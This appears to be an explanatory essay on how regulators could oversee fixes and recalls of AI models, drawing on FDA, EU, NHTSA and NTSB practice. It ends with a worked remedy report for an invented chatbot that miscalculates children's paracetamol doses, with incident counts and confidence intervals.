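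FDA can also approve some changes to AI devices in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *Recent Amendments*, a list of regulatory changes, dates the agency's final guidance on these plans to 2024.

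Such plans suit predictable updates, such as retraining a scan-reading system on images from new hospitals. They are less useful for unexpected defects, since nobody can describe the correction before the defect is found. They also deal mainly with testing before release, so they cannot replace a count of incidents afterwards. But AI developers could adopt part of the idea by agreeing with a regulator in advance on how they would test an urgent fix.

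### Should regulators be able to recall a model?

The European Commission has had the power to order recalls of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can also request information and access to models. Recalling a hosted model could mean withdrawing it or returning to an earlier version. A recall of an open-weight model could stop further official downloads but could not retrieve existing copies.

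A recall power alone would not provide evidence that fixes work. If AI regulators copied only the completion reports from vehicle recalls, a developer could report 100 percent completion within a day without showing that users were safer. NHTSA's recall queries are a better model because the agency can request data on exposure, predictions and results. A company that does not answer fully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day per violation, according to the Waymo letter.

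Others have proposed a separate investigation body, such as the National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has called for. The NTSB discovered that a remote assistant had misled a Waymo car. An AI investigator with access to logs could similarly establish whether a harmful reply came from the model, its instructions, a failed filter or another firm's product.

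One objection to both ideas is the amount of work they require. NHTSA's letter to Tesla contained 17 requests, many with a dozen parts, and a small developer could spend months answering something similar. The work should match the danger, as GHTF (2010), an international group of device regulators and manufacturers, recommended for corrective actions. A prompt test might be enough for a minor fault, while a fault that could kill people would justify counts from live use and an outside review.

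Delay is a more serious objection. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice ten times a day, waiting two weeks for proof that a fix works would allow another 140 cases. Regulators should therefore allow urgent releases without this proof, but require the developer to save the faulty version, record a prediction of the fix's effect and report the results later.

Existing EU rules mostly allow this. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a company investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Informing them is much quicker than waiting for permission. The code for general-purpose models could cause more delay, because some deliberate changes require a full risk assessment before release. In an emergency, a developer could restrict the model or return to a version it has already assessed while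 it completes the new assessment.

Companies also have legitimate reasons for confidentiality, because conversations contain personal information and details of a weak safeguard could help people get around it. But a regulator can publish the number of relevant conversations and incidents without revealing either. NHTSA requires companies to submit a public version of their answers with only the confidential parts removed, yet Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of its first answers about the Autopilot remedy. An AI rule should therefore list the totals that a company may not withhold.

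The objection about false precision is partly right. A claim of "75 percent fewer harmful replies" sounds exact even if it depends on a doubtful definition and an unreliable grader. A legal pass mark would make this worse, because developers would have a reason to choose definitions that produced good scores. A better rule would require companies to disclose their definitions, counts and uncertainty, and would allow "unclear" as a result.

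### A remedy report for an invented chatbot

Suppose a chatbot sometimes reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give. A 33-pound child weighs 15 kilograms. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, the right dose is 225 milligrams, but the chatbot suggests 495. A single dose of that size would rarely cause serious harm, but repeated doses could.

The company writes a fix and needs three days to release it safely. In the meantime, it shows every user who asks about a dose a notice to check the packet or ask a pharmacist. Its report could look like this:

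| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident definition | A reply that suggests over 110 percent of the maximum dose for the child's weight |
| Exposure definition | Conversations in which a user asks for a child's dose and gives the weight in pounds |
| Prediction, recorded on 26 February | 90 percent fewer incidents per conversation, because failures on 200 withheld prompts fell from 120 to 12 |
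| Version log | 2 March: a random half of accounts move from version 4.2 to 4.3. 5 March: the other accounts follow. 31 March: some business customers still use 4.2 and account for 10 percent of relevant conversations |
| Outcome, 2 to 5 March | 60 incidents in 20,000 conversations with version 4.2, and 15 in 20,000 with version 4.3 |
| Remedy effectiveness | 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 55 to 87 percent |
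| Side effects | Refusals of ordinary questions about doses rose from 2 to 3 percent |
| Known injuries | One before the update and none after it, too few for a comparison |
| Next review | 1 June, using whichever version is then live |

The fix clearly helped, but the company's prediction of a 90 percent fall was too optimistic, since it lies outside the interval. The company should read the 15 remaining failures to find out what its test prompts missed. A tenth of relevant conversations still use the old version, so the fall across all products is about 68 percent (0.9 × 75) if the error was equally common everywhere.

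The interval does not cover mistakes in finding incidents. Suppose software flags the overdoses, and pharmacists then read 2,000 unflagged replies from each group and find no others. By the rule of three, up to about 0.15 percent of unflagged replies could still contain overdoses, or 30 in each group. The true counts might then be 90 and 45, and the fix would have prevented only half of the overdoses. The company should publish this calculation beside the headline figure and have the pharmacists read a larger sample.

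On 1 June, the company will repeat the prompt tests with new examples and count incidents in another 20,000 conversations. It commits to reopening the case if it finds more than 20. If the true rate has stayed at 15 per 20,000, chance alone would push the count above 20 about one time in 12, so a count just over the limit would justify an investigation but would not prove that a later update had undone the fix.
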